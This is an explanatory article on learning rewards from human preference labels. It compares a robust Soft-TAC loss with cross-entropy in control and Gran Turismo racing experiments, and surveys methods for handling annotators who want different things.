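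A wrong label can also reverse the learned order if its two items are far enough apart. Suppose nine correctly labelled pairs each have a gap of 1, and one wrongly labelled pair has a gap of 10. Cross-entropy is then lowest at w ≈ −0.02, which puts the nine correctly labelled pairs in the wrong order. The Soft-TAC loss is lowest for large positive w, which orders those nine pairs correctly. This is an advantage, but training does not always reach such values. If w starts at 0 and follows the average slope of all ten labels in small steps, it settles at about −0.03, because near zero the wide gap outweighs the other nine pairs. If w starts anywhere above 0.03, it rises and the order comes out right.

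Such dead ends are hard to avoid with symmetric losses. A convex loss, whose curve never bends downwards, has no false minima when the reward is linear. But a loss for two labels that is both convex and symmetric must be a straight line. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to any number of classes and shows that the unhinged loss is the only useful type with both properties. For a pair of trajectories, the unhinged loss is 1 − Δ when the annotator chose the first.

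### Evidence from losses of the same shape

Ghosh and colleagues had already tested a loss like Soft-TAC on noisy labels. Their loss was 2 − 2u, where u is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. For two classes, it has the same form as Soft-TAC. They trained networks to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and flipped some of the training labels. With clean labels, this loss and cross-entropy both reached 88% accuracy. With 15% of labels flipped, this loss reached 85% and cross-entropy reached 77%. With 30% flipped, this loss reached 74% and cross-entropy reached 65%.

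Ghosh and colleagues warn that training can be slow because the gradient fades once the predictions become confident. On one set of news articles with clean labels, training with their loss reached 87%, compared with 91% for cross-entropy.

Nishimori and colleagues applied such losses to reward models a year before the Sony AI study. Their sigmoid loss is the Soft-TAC loss with a different scale. In one experiment, a reward network compared pairs of handwritten digit images in which the larger digit had the higher reward. The researchers generated 10,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry model and flipped some at random. The table shows how often the trained network picked the larger digit in new pairs, averaged over five runs.

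| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid loss | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Unhinged loss | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid loss was far more robust to wrong labels than cross-entropy. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it did worst of the three when few labels were wrong, so symmetry alone does not make a good loss. The network went through the data 100 times, long enough to memorise wrong labels, and deep networks can memorise even completely random ones. A linear reward with eight weights can memorise much less, so it may benefit less from a robust loss.

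Nishimori and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Another language model judged its answers against reference answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, training with the sigmoid loss gave win rates of 82.1% and 60.7% on two public datasets, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for cross-entropy. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss still led by 1.3 and 3.0 percentage points.

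They prove that learning the correct order is enough to improve on the starting policy, but the proof is for an agent that gives a single answer and receives a score for it, not a robot that takes risks over many steps. They also assume that errors are equally likely on every pair, though they acknowledge that people probably make more mistakes when the answers are similar.

### Landing, reaching and hopping

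Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy on three standard simulated tasks, using human labels with no artificial noise added. They searched the same learning rates and batch sizes for both losses and used the same rule to stop training. That rule never replaced a reward model with one that had a lower TAC, so the cross-entropy models also got some of the benefit of TAC. The p-values below come from one-sided tests of whether Soft-TAC is better.

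One of the researchers supplied the 148 labelled pairs for Lunar Lander. For each loss, the team fitted ten linear reward models from different random starts and trained an agent on each. They tested five late checkpoints of every agent in five episodes each. Agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of episodes (standard error 12 points) and those trained with cross-entropy in 50% (standard error 17 points), but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Agents trained on the task's own reward always landed on the pad.

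The reported standard error for cross-entropy is the largest possible for ten values between 0 and 1 that average 0.5. About five of the ten reward models must therefore have produced agents that always landed on the pad, and the other five must have produced agents that never did. This makes the effective sample size closer to ten per loss function than to hundreds of landings. Soft-TAC agents also landed safely beside the pad in 14% of episodes, while cross-entropy agents never did (p = 0.08).

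The two losses ordered the labelled pairs about equally well, with an average TAC of 0.84 for Soft-TAC and 0.83 for cross-entropy. Soft-TAC produced larger weights, with an average crash penalty of 18.6 against 11.0 and an average safe-landing bonus of 32.9 against 17.9. The larger weights had less effect than they would in a reward with fixed terms, because all eight weights were learned and the training algorithm automatically adjusted its bonus for varied actions.

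Learned weights could at least replace manual tuning. The success rate with Soft-TAC was 70%, similar to the 63% that practitioners achieved with TAC (p = 0.41) and significantly higher than the 20% they achieved without it (p = 0.04).

For Reacher and Hopper, the comparisons came from the ratings Kharyal and colleagues collected for R4. Muslimani and colleagues left out pairs with equal ratings and trained separate reward models for each person. Each reward model averaged three neural networks. For every combination of person and loss, they trained ten agents from different random starts and tested ten late checkpoints of each in ten episodes. The table shows the average return under the task's own reward, where higher is better.

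| Annotator | Reacher, cross-entropy | Reacher, Soft-TAC | Hopper, cross-entropy | Hopper, Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.4 | −13.3 | 973 | 932 |
| 2 | −53.2 | −21.0 | 1,019 | 955 |
| 3 | −17.6 | −14.2 | 759 | 1,127 |
| 4 | −31.4 | −22.7 | 938 | 952 |
| 5 | −51.8 | −48.4 | 1,121 | 956 |
| 6 | −15.5 | −20.3 | 1,138 | 1,143 |
| 7 | −30.3 | −23.0 | – | – |
| Average | −30.6 | −23.3 | 991 | 1,011 |

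The annotator numbers are separate for each task, so annotator 1 in Reacher is not necessarily annotator 1 in Hopper.

In Reacher, Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven annotators, but the difference just misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055). Its average lead is 7.3, which falls to 3.2 without annotator 2. In Hopper, each loss did better for three annotators, and Soft-TAC's average lead of 20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Without annotator 3, cross-entropy leads by 50.

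The results differed much more between annotators than between losses. In Reacher, the average returns for each annotator ranged from −13 to −48 with Soft-TAC and from −14 to −53 with cross-entropy, a spread about five times the average gap between the losses. Most of this spread seems to come from the annotators, since the returns for annotator 5 were poor with both losses and those for annotators 1, 3 and 6 were comparatively good with both. In Hopper, the standard deviation between annotators was 100 with Soft-TAC and 138 with cross-entropy, at least five times the gap between the losses. But repeated training runs for the same annotator also varied a lot in Hopper, with standard errors of 32 to 159, so it is less clear how much the annotators mattered.

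Converting ratings into comparisons also limits what we can learn about noise from these tasks. One person's 159 Reacher ratings, for example, became 10,103 pairs, which cannot contradict one another because they all come from a single ranking. If the person misjudges a clip, many of the pairs that contain it will be wrong. The toy example, by contrast, has one wrong label that conflicts with correct ones.

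Agents trained with either loss also performed much worse than agents trained on the true reward, which averaged −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper. The Hopper return was about two and a half times that with either loss. Kharyal and colleagues' R4 agents did worse than the Soft-TAC agents in Reacher and better in Hopper, but the two studies trained their reward models and agents differently, so this comparison is not a direct test of the losses.

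The returns measure success at the task, not agreement with each annotator. In Reacher, the annotators' written guidance was to prefer slow, controlled movements to fast, unstable ones. An annotator who weighted this preference more heavily than the task's reward does could get a lower return even if the reward model learned their preference perfectly. The poor returns for annotator 5 could therefore come from inconsistent ratings or from an unusual idea of good behaviour.

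## Do different learned rewards make racing agents drive differently?

Muslimani and colleagues also compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy in Gran Turismo 7, a PlayStation racing game with realistic car physics. They chose racing because people want different things from a driver, and they tried to learn rewards for fast, aggressive and timid driving. The resulting agents drove very differently. In a three-lap race, agents trained on the aggressive Soft-TAC reward collided with other cars 24 times on average, while those trained on the timid one collided once.

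### How reward weights steer a racing agent

The experiments build on GT Sophy, an earlier racing agent from Sony AI. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it won a head-to-head competition against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. The agent steers and either accelerates or brakes ten times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms that designers wrote by hand. Muslimani and colleagues learned the weights of three of these terms from preferences.

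Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* explains that the progress term is the distance the car has advanced since the last step, which the game measures along the track's centreline. Every completed lap covers the same distance along the centreline, so without discounting, a slow lap would earn as much progress reward as a fast one. With the discount used in the Gran Turismo 7 experiments, a reward loses half its value if it comes about 6.6 seconds later, so the agent earns more by covering ground sooner.

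The overtaking term rewards the agent for gaining ground on nearby opponents and penalises it when they gain ground on it. Wurman and colleagues added this term because rewarding progress alone did not make the agent try to win. It would learn to follow a fast opponent and collect progress reward without risking a crash. The collision term penalises contact with other cars. The default reward weights progress at 1 and the overtaking and collision terms at 0.5 each.

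Earlier work had shown that such weights change how an agent drives. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of GT Sophy's collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and race stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained a Gran Turismo agent under many different weights and gave it the current weights as an input, so that a user can choose its style after training. Higher penalties on fuel use or tyre wear let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but made each lap two to three seconds slower. Reversing the sign of the tyre-wear penalty made the agent slide through corners on purpose. In both studies, people set the weights directly, whereas Muslimani and colleagues asked whether they could be set from preferences instead.

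### Preferences about speed and aggression

All the preference data came from the Circuit de la Sarthe, a 13.6-kilometre track with long straights. The researchers used 19 of the game's 552 cars, ranging from slow to very powerful.

The preferences for fast driving came from lap times, not human judgments. The game's built-in driver produced 56 recordings of a car alone on the track. A program repeatedly drew five recordings at random, ranked them by lap time and split the ranking into pairs, preferring the recording with the shorter lap time in each. Removing duplicates left 1,429 of the 1,540 possible pairs. Since the recordings covered all 19 cars, most pairs compared two different cars.

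To record both aggressive and timid driving, the researchers trained agents on slightly modified versions of GT Sophy's reward. Each agent started last in a field of 20 cars and raced three laps against either built-in drivers or copies of itself. The researchers recorded 81 races and discarded two in which the agent did not finish. They sorted the remaining 79 into 21 groups of three to five races with the same car and type of opponent.

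Domain experts then ranked the videos in each group from most aggressive to most timid. Aggressive driving meant trying to overtake often, even if that led to more collisions and leaving the track more often. Timid driving meant keeping a distance from other cars and going more slowly. The rankings gave 118 pairs, which serve for both styles because the timid preference is the reverse of the aggressive one in each pair. Unlike the speed data, these pairs never compare different cars.

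The experts judged whole races, which ran from 2,040 to 12,407 steps, or about 3 to 21 minutes. Muslimani and colleagues checked whether shorter excerpts were enough to score a reward function. Excerpts of at least 500 steps, or 50 seconds, gave scores comparable to those from full races, but shorter excerpts matched them less well. The researchers also recomputed the TAC of several random reward functions on samples of 25 to 100 pairs. The average score stayed about the same at every sample size, and its standard error shrank as the samples grew.

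### Learning one or two weights

In the fast-driving experiment, the agent races alone and the reward has one unknown weight, w:

reward = w × progress + fixed terms

In the races against opponents, progress keeps its default weight of 1 and the reward has two unknown weights:

reward = progress + w₁ × overtaking − w₂ × collision + fixed terms

The researchers picked these weights because they expected them to matter most for the driving styles. No weight could fall below 0, so the fit could remove the reward for overtaking but could not penalize overtaking or reward collisions.

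For each style and each loss, they fitted the weights six times from different random starts and trained a new agent with each set of weights. They also trained agents on the default reward for comparison. Training each agent took about 13 million updates of its neural networks, using driving data from 15 PlayStations. The first version of the study, in January 2026, had only three fits for each loss and style, which the researchers considered too few for statistical tests. They added three more fits and the tests in the November version.

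The preferences covered 19 cars, but the researchers trained and tested the agents in all 552. In the fast-driving test, the agent drove three laps alone, and its best lap counted. In the test with opponents, it started last behind 19 built-in drivers and raced for three laps. An overtaking attempt meant moving from behind an opponent to ahead of it while within 40 metres of it. A collision counted if the agent was moving towards the other car faster than a set speed, and an off-track instance meant at least one tyre had left the track.

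The table gives the average weights and results. Final place runs from 0 for the winner to 19 for last place. The default reward has different results in the aggressive and timid tests because the researchers separately chose which checkpoints to test for each style.

| Style and reward | Weights | Lap time | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Off-track instances | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
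| Fast, Soft-TAC | progress 7.2 | 270.7 s | – | – | – | – |
| Fast, cross-entropy | progress 0.48 | 277.7 s | – | – | – | – |
| Fast, default | progress 1 | 276.0 s | – | – | – | – |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | overtaking 2.8, collision 0.06 | – | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | overtaking 1.4, collision 0 | – | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, default | overtaking 0.5, collision 0.5 | – | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
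| Timid, Soft-TAC | overtaking 0, collision 2.8 | – | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | overtaking 0, collision 0.98 | – | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
| Timid, default | overtaking 0.5, collision 0.5 | – | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |

The researchers list nine evaluation seeds for aggressive driving and six for each of the other styles, but they report six pairs of learned weights per loss for every style, including aggressive driving.

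### Fast driving

Soft-TAC agents lapped the circuit 7.0 seconds faster than cross-entropy agents and 5.3 seconds faster than agents trained on the default reward. Both differences are significant (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests), and every Soft-TAC agent had a better average lap time than every agent in the other two groups. Compared with the built-in driver in the same car, Soft-TAC agents took 2.9% less time, default agents 0.9% less and cross-entropy agents 0.4% less.

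The lap times exclude laps that took longer than 30 minutes, which the researchers counted as incomplete. On average, each cross-entropy agent failed to complete a lap in time with 11 of the 552 cars, compared with 5 for each default agent and about 1 for each Soft-TAC agent. Soft-TAC's advantage over both cross-entropy (p = 0.003) and the default reward (p = 0.015) was also significant on this measure.

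Cross-entropy agents were therefore slower than agents whose reward had not been fitted to a preference for speed. This is less surprising given the weights, since cross-entropy cut the progress weight to about half its default value, while Soft-TAC raised it about sevenfold.

A larger progress weight makes every fixed penalty smaller relative to the reward for progress, as with the delivery robot that accepted more damage when the reward for parcels increased. It also reduces the influence of the learning algorithm's bonus for varied actions, which had a constant weight here, unlike in Lunar Lander.

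Weaker penalties do not always produce faster laps. When Wurman and colleagues completely removed GT Sophy's penalty for leaving the course, its laps on another track became slower. The gain in the Soft-TAC experiment came from a particular change in the balance between progress and the other terms, and the researchers did not test how lap times vary across the whole range of weights.

### Why the two losses chose different weights

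Muslimani and colleagues trace the gap in progress weights to a small set of pairs that the reward ranked in the wrong order, fewer than 2% of the total under either loss. With cross-entropy, these pairs produced large gradients that cancelled the small gradients from the many correctly ordered pairs, so the weight stopped rising at about 0.5. With Soft-TAC, the gradients from the misordered pairs shrank almost to zero, so the correctly ordered pairs kept increasing the weight.

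Even a few pairs that contradict the majority can limit the weight learned with cross-entropy. In a set of 100 pairs that differ only in progress, for example, the preferred recording might be ahead by 10 units in 98 pairs and behind by 10 units in the other two. Cross-entropy would then settle on a progress weight of w = ln(49)/10, or about 0.39, while Soft-TAC would keep increasing w until training stops.

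In the real experiment, five of the six Soft-TAC fits ended with a progress weight between 7.2 and 8.2, and the sixth ended at 3.9. The cross-entropy fits all ended between 0.47 and 0.51. One would expect this pattern if cross-entropy had reached its minimum by the end of training but the weight was still rising under Soft-TAC.

A program labelled the pairs from recorded lap times, so the misordered ones cannot be human labelling errors. They must be pairs in which the faster recording earned a lower return than the slower one. With only one adjustable weight, the reward model could do little to correct them. The researchers recommend Soft-TAC for such preferences, which the reward's features cannot fit.

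They give this account for the fast-driving reward. In the races with opponents, the weights differ in the same direction but by less. Soft-TAC's overtaking weight for aggressive driving is about twice cross-entropy's, and its collision weight for timid driving is nearly three times as large.

### The same reward on a second track

The researchers also tested whether a reward using the progress weights learned at Sarthe would transfer to another track. They used the same weights to train new agents from scratch on Autodromo Lago Maggiore, which has many linked corners and changes in height, without collecting any new preferences.

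At Maggiore, Soft-TAC agents averaged 135.9 seconds per lap, compared with 137.4 for cross-entropy and 136.3 for the default reward. They had no incomplete laps, while cross-entropy agents had 15 and default agents had 1. The three rewards ranked in the same order as at Sarthe, but Soft-TAC's lead was smaller as a share of lap time, falling from 2.5% to 1.1% over cross-entropy and from 1.9% to 0.4% over the default reward. These lap times already appeared in the January version, which used three agents per reward, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. They did not try the aggressive and timid rewards on a second track.

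### Aggressive and timid driving

The rewards learned with both losses fit the labels. For aggressive driving, training raised the overtaking weight and reduced the collision penalty to zero or nearly zero. For timid driving, it removed the reward for overtaking and raised the collision penalty above its default.

The Soft-TAC rewards produced two different kinds of driver. Compared with timid agents, aggressive agents had 24 times as many collisions, 13 times as many off-track instances and 3 times as many overtaking attempts. They also finished about one and a half places higher. All four differences are significant, with corrected p-values of 0.004 or less.

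The comparison between loss functions is less clear. Among the aggressive agents, those trained with Soft-TAC left the track twice as often as those trained with cross-entropy, a difference about five times its standard error. The Soft-TAC agents also had five more collisions per race, but that difference is no larger than its standard error. Overtaking attempts did not differ significantly, and average finishing places were almost identical.

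Agents trained with the aggressive Soft-TAC reward had more than twice as many collisions and off-track instances as agents trained with the default reward. They did not attempt more overtakes, even though their reward's overtaking weight was more than five times the default. Muslimani and colleagues interpret the collisions as a sign that the agents drove close to other cars, and the off-track instances as attempts to gain an advantage by cutting corners. However, the aggressive agents finished slightly lower on average than the default agents.

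Among the timid agents, those trained with Soft-TAC were more cautious than those trained with cross-entropy on every measure. They had fewer than half as many collisions and about a quarter as many off-track instances, attempted fewer overtakes and finished further back. None of these differences is significant after correction for multiple tests, although the difference in off-track instances is very close (p = 0.052). The timid Soft-TAC agents do differ significantly from agents trained with the default reward on all four measures. They started last and on average gained less than one place over three laps.

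The paper formally tests the contrast between aggressive and timid agents only for Soft-TAC, but the cross-entropy agents also had two distinguishable styles. They differed clearly in collisions, with 19.0 per race for the aggressive version and 2.5 for the timid one, a gap nearly four times its standard error. They also differed in the expected direction in overtaking attempts (3.6 and 2.1), off-track instances (3.9 and 2.8) and final place (16.6 and 17.5), but each of these gaps is less than twice its standard error.

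## What happens when the annotators want different things?

Muslimani and colleagues fitted separate reward models for the aggressive and timid drivers in Gran Turismo 7. The two sets of labels were exact opposites, so combining them in one dataset would have given every pair one vote each way. Cross-entropy would have pulled every return difference Δ towards zero. With Soft-TAC, the two votes would have cancelled exactly, leaving the weights at their starting values. Even so, engineers usually pool labels from many people and fit one reward model to them.

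### One reward for everyone

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a fast drive and 40% prefer a slow one. The reward difference Δ that minimises cross-entropy is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward drives fast for everyone. It would do the same if 51% or 99% preferred the fast drive, because the minority's votes reduce Δ without changing which drive has the higher reward.

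The smaller scale also doesn't prove that people disagree, because careless labelling shrinks it too. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Soft-TAC removes even this sign of disagreement, because its average loss on the 60/40 split, 1 − 0.2·tanh(Δ), keeps falling as the score gap Δ grows.

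The reward's scale does affect behaviour if the training algorithm adds a term of fixed size. For example, with a bonus of weight 1 for varied actions, an agent that chooses once between the two styles would drive fast 60% of the time. This matches the vote, but a random passenger would get their preferred style on only 52% of trips, compared with 60% if the agent always drove fast.

### Pooled labels as a vote

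*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines **hidden context** as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a dataset mixes both kinds of label, whether the annotator was told to prefer helpful answers or harmless ones.

They prove that pooled fitting then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score.

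Now add a medium speed to the example. The 60% rank the styles fast, medium, slow, and the 40% rank them medium, slow, fast.

| Style | Share preferring it to the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% (medium), 60% (slow) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Medium | 40% (fast), 100% (slow) | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Slow | 40% (fast), 0% (medium) | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The agent now drives at medium speed, although 60% of people prefer fast to both alternatives. If the engineers removed the slow clips, fast would win again without any change in people's preferences.

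The 60% could also make fast win by misreporting their preferences. If they claimed to rank medium last, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for fast, 0.5 for slow and 0.4 for medium. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive whenever an engineer pools their labels.

Real reward models only approximate a Borda count because comparisons are sparse and the reward has a restricted form, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. For example, a reward equal to a weight times speed cannot be highest at medium speed. If the three speeds are evenly spaced, the best weight for these labels is about 0.58, so the agent drives fast.

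A Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward is higher for answers that leave the grants out, even though this information bothers the majority only slightly and matters greatly to the minority.

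If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit. In general, though, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons in which each person simply picks the option they like better. For people who follow the Bradley–Terry model, whose mistakes carry some information about strength of preference, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best achievable average benefit is at most

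(β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

times the average benefit of the Borda winner, where β measures how decisively people choose. The bound is 1.17 at β = 1 and 6.4 at β = 5. It grows without limit as people become more decisive.

Some evidence suggests that pooling labels from different annotators harms reward models for simulated robots. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labelled pairs fixed. As the number of annotators grew, agents did worse if their reward model processed all clips with a single network, but their performance held steady if the model could route clips to different specialised networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a method designed for one annotator on crowd-sourced human labels. The method did badly on two tasks. The researchers suspect that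 the crowd held several distinct preferences, but they did not test this.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option. If the annotator preferred A to B, the loss is

−ln Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

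This is the probit loss with a spread that the model can learn. In a synthetic test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The ordinary reward followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly gave a wide spread to the options above 0.8.

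The researchers then used human labels on chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without information about which instruction each label followed.

A designer can use the spread to avoid options that some people would strongly dislike. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, one version of the model ranked a harmful answer first on 13% of adversarial prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores.

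Comparisons alone do not determine the spread. A difference in means of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts that 60% prefer A, and so does a difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues show that two extra labels per answer solve this problem, one for whether the answer exceeds a low threshold for quality and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. But an agent still cannot determine from the correct spread which passenger wants to go slowly.

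### One model per person

The most direct remedy is to fit a reward to each person's labels and train a separate policy on it. Muslimani and colleagues did this in Reacher and Hopper, where results varied more between annotators than between losses. However, this leaves fewer labels for fitting each reward. A dataset of 10,000 labels from 100 people contains only 100 per person.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, simulated users who wanted the HalfCheetah or Hopper robot to move in a particular way, such as at a certain speed. Training separate policies took 2.6 hours for 12 users and 22 hours for 100. With 100 users and error-free labels, average satisfaction ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 across four set-ups, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The policies mostly suited users who wanted slow movement, even though every reward model ranked at least 90% of held-out pairs correctly.

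### A code for each person

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one reward model for everyone but give it an extra input that describes the person. Their method, VPL, works as follows:

1. An encoder network reads several labelled pairs from one person and estimates a code z, a short list of numbers.
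2. The reward model takes both the state and the code, r(s, z), and learns from that person's labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term in the loss keeps the codes close to a standard distribution.
3. A single policy, which also takes the code as input, trains on the rewards for many different codes.
4. A new user labels a few pairs, the encoder estimates their code, and the policy uses it without further training.

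The rewards for different codes had very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy on all of them. So Poddar and colleagues replaced each state's reward with the average predicted chance that the user would prefer that state to others in the data. This puts every reward between 0 and 1, and is in effect a Borda count within one person's preferences.

They tested VPL with simulated users who wanted an agent to reach different places in a maze, a robot arm to put a box in one of two spots, or a household robot to put a bowl in one of five. With an ordinary pooled reward, the maze agent settled on a wrong goal and the robot arm put the box in a random spot. With VPL, the maze agent reached each user's goal about as reliably as an agent that was given the goal, and the robot arm put the box in the right place. Choosing the most informative pairs for a new user to label halved the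 number of labels needed.

In these tasks, the policies differed as intended, but the users' goals were few and clearly separate. When Kim and Choi tested VPL on users whose preferences varied over a continuous range, it did worse than separate models in all four set-ups with 100 users and error-free labels. It also took longer to train, at 28 hours. Kim and Choi were comparing VPL with their own new method, and part of the gap may be because they adapted VPL less carefully.

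VPL also needs to know which labels came from the same person.

### A shared set of preferences

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method that can work without annotators' identities. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. For every labelled pair, P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. One direction might correspond to speed and another to keeping right. P3L also keeps the opposite of each direction, since some people may want less speed.

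When a new user labels some pairs, P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict those labels well. It then computes the user's reward for a trajectory by applying the weighted sum of the directions to the trajectory's list of numbers. A second version of P3L uses annotators' identities to train the network so that trajectories preferred by the same person get similar lists.

The tests again used simulated users, each with a single objective. The table shows average returns on a simulated motorway, measured by each user's objective. Higher values are better.

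| The user wants | Pooled reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| The right-hand lane | 15.9 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| No collisions | −6.3 | −18.1 | −11.0 | −20.5 |

P3L clearly helped the user who wanted the right-hand lane. The differences for the fast driver were small compared with the variation between test runs. The cautious driver did best with the pooled reward, even though both versions of P3L predicted that user's labels more accurately. Kalra and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few varied examples of cautious driving.

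In a version of Reacher with four possible goals, P3L worked for all four users. The average return was 16.7 with the pooled reward, 31.7 with P3L using user identities, and 28.6 with P3L without them. When the researchers left one user out of the training data and then asked that user for 30 labels, P3L still averaged 32.6 with identities and 22.7 without.

Identities mattered much more in a simulated kitchen where each of four users wanted the robot to do a different task, such as opening the microwave or turning on the light. The robot did the right task in 66% of attempts with identities and 5% without. It succeeded in 10% of attempts with VPL and never with the pooled reward.

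Adapting to a new user required between 15 and 250 labels in the main experiments. The four-task kitchen required 180, which would take a person 9 to 15 minutes at the three to five seconds per pair that Christiano and colleagues reported. P3L then has to train a new policy for that user, whereas VPL reuses one policy for everyone.

### One reward per group

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between one policy for everyone and a separate policy for each person. They argue that a company cannot realistically validate a policy for every customer when the robot is a medical device, such as a powered exoskeleton.

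Their method, PREC, sorts people into a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward model. It first trains a shared network on everyone's trajectories, without using the labels. It then assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their labels, refits every reward model to its group, and repeats both steps eight times. People outside a group still count for 5% in its fit, so a small group's reward doesn't depend on just a handful of labels. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group.

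Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who differed in how they weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy use. Each user marked 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. With three or five groups, users were more satisfied on average than with a single pooled policy or with separate policies, and the least satisfied 30% also did better. These advantages largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

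Users did not benefit equally from the improvement. For the four-legged robot Ant, satisfaction averaged 0.47 over all users but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30%, again with 1 as the maximum.

The best number of reward models depends on how many labels each user gives. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user in Hopper, one reward model per group of users gave the highest average satisfaction at 10 to 50 labels, and one per user gave the highest at 500. The pooled policy worked well for the least satisfied users when labels were scarce, but its results for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

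Someone also has to choose the number of groups, and PREC will produce that many even if everyone wants the same thing. Splitting people into more groups can only improve the best possible fit to the training labels, because each extra reward model can fit its group's labelling mistakes. A better fit is therefore no evidence that the groups differ in what they want. Kim and colleagues could check their groups against the users' true preferences because they had written those preferences themselves.

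With real annotators, engineers could set aside some of each person's labels and check whether the reward for that person's group predicts them better than the pooled reward does. This check is imprecise for anyone who gives few labels. If someone gives 50 labels and the engineers set aside 10, each wrong prediction lowers the measured accuracy by 10 percentage points.

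## Can agents behave differently although no preference was captured?

Two agents trained on different labels may drive differently for reasons other than the labels. In the racing study, Muslimani and colleagues also chose which version of each agent to test, which features the reward could learn from and how large the weights could grow. These choices could produce distinct driving styles even if the learned rewards did not match anyone's preferences.

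Training can change behaviour even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that training the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, and two other families of models improved little or got worse.

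Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. The training algorithm may have amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. The model may also have seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards help when a model can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt, because some of the random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

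The racing agents learned from scratch, so they had no such habits to amplify. But their rewards also contained fixed terms, from which an agent learns to race regardless of the learned weights. Competent driving is therefore weak evidence that the learned part of the reward is right.

### Choosing which checkpoint to test

Muslimani and colleagues saved each agent's policy every five epochs and tested it on a small subset of the 552 cars. Training lasted about 2,200 epochs, so each agent had roughly 440 checkpoints. For aggressive driving, they dropped the slowest quarter of the checkpoints and any with fewer than seven overtaking attempts. For timid driving, they kept the 15% with the fewest overtaking attempts. They then tested the remaining checkpoints on all 552 cars and reported the one that drove most aggressively or most timidly.

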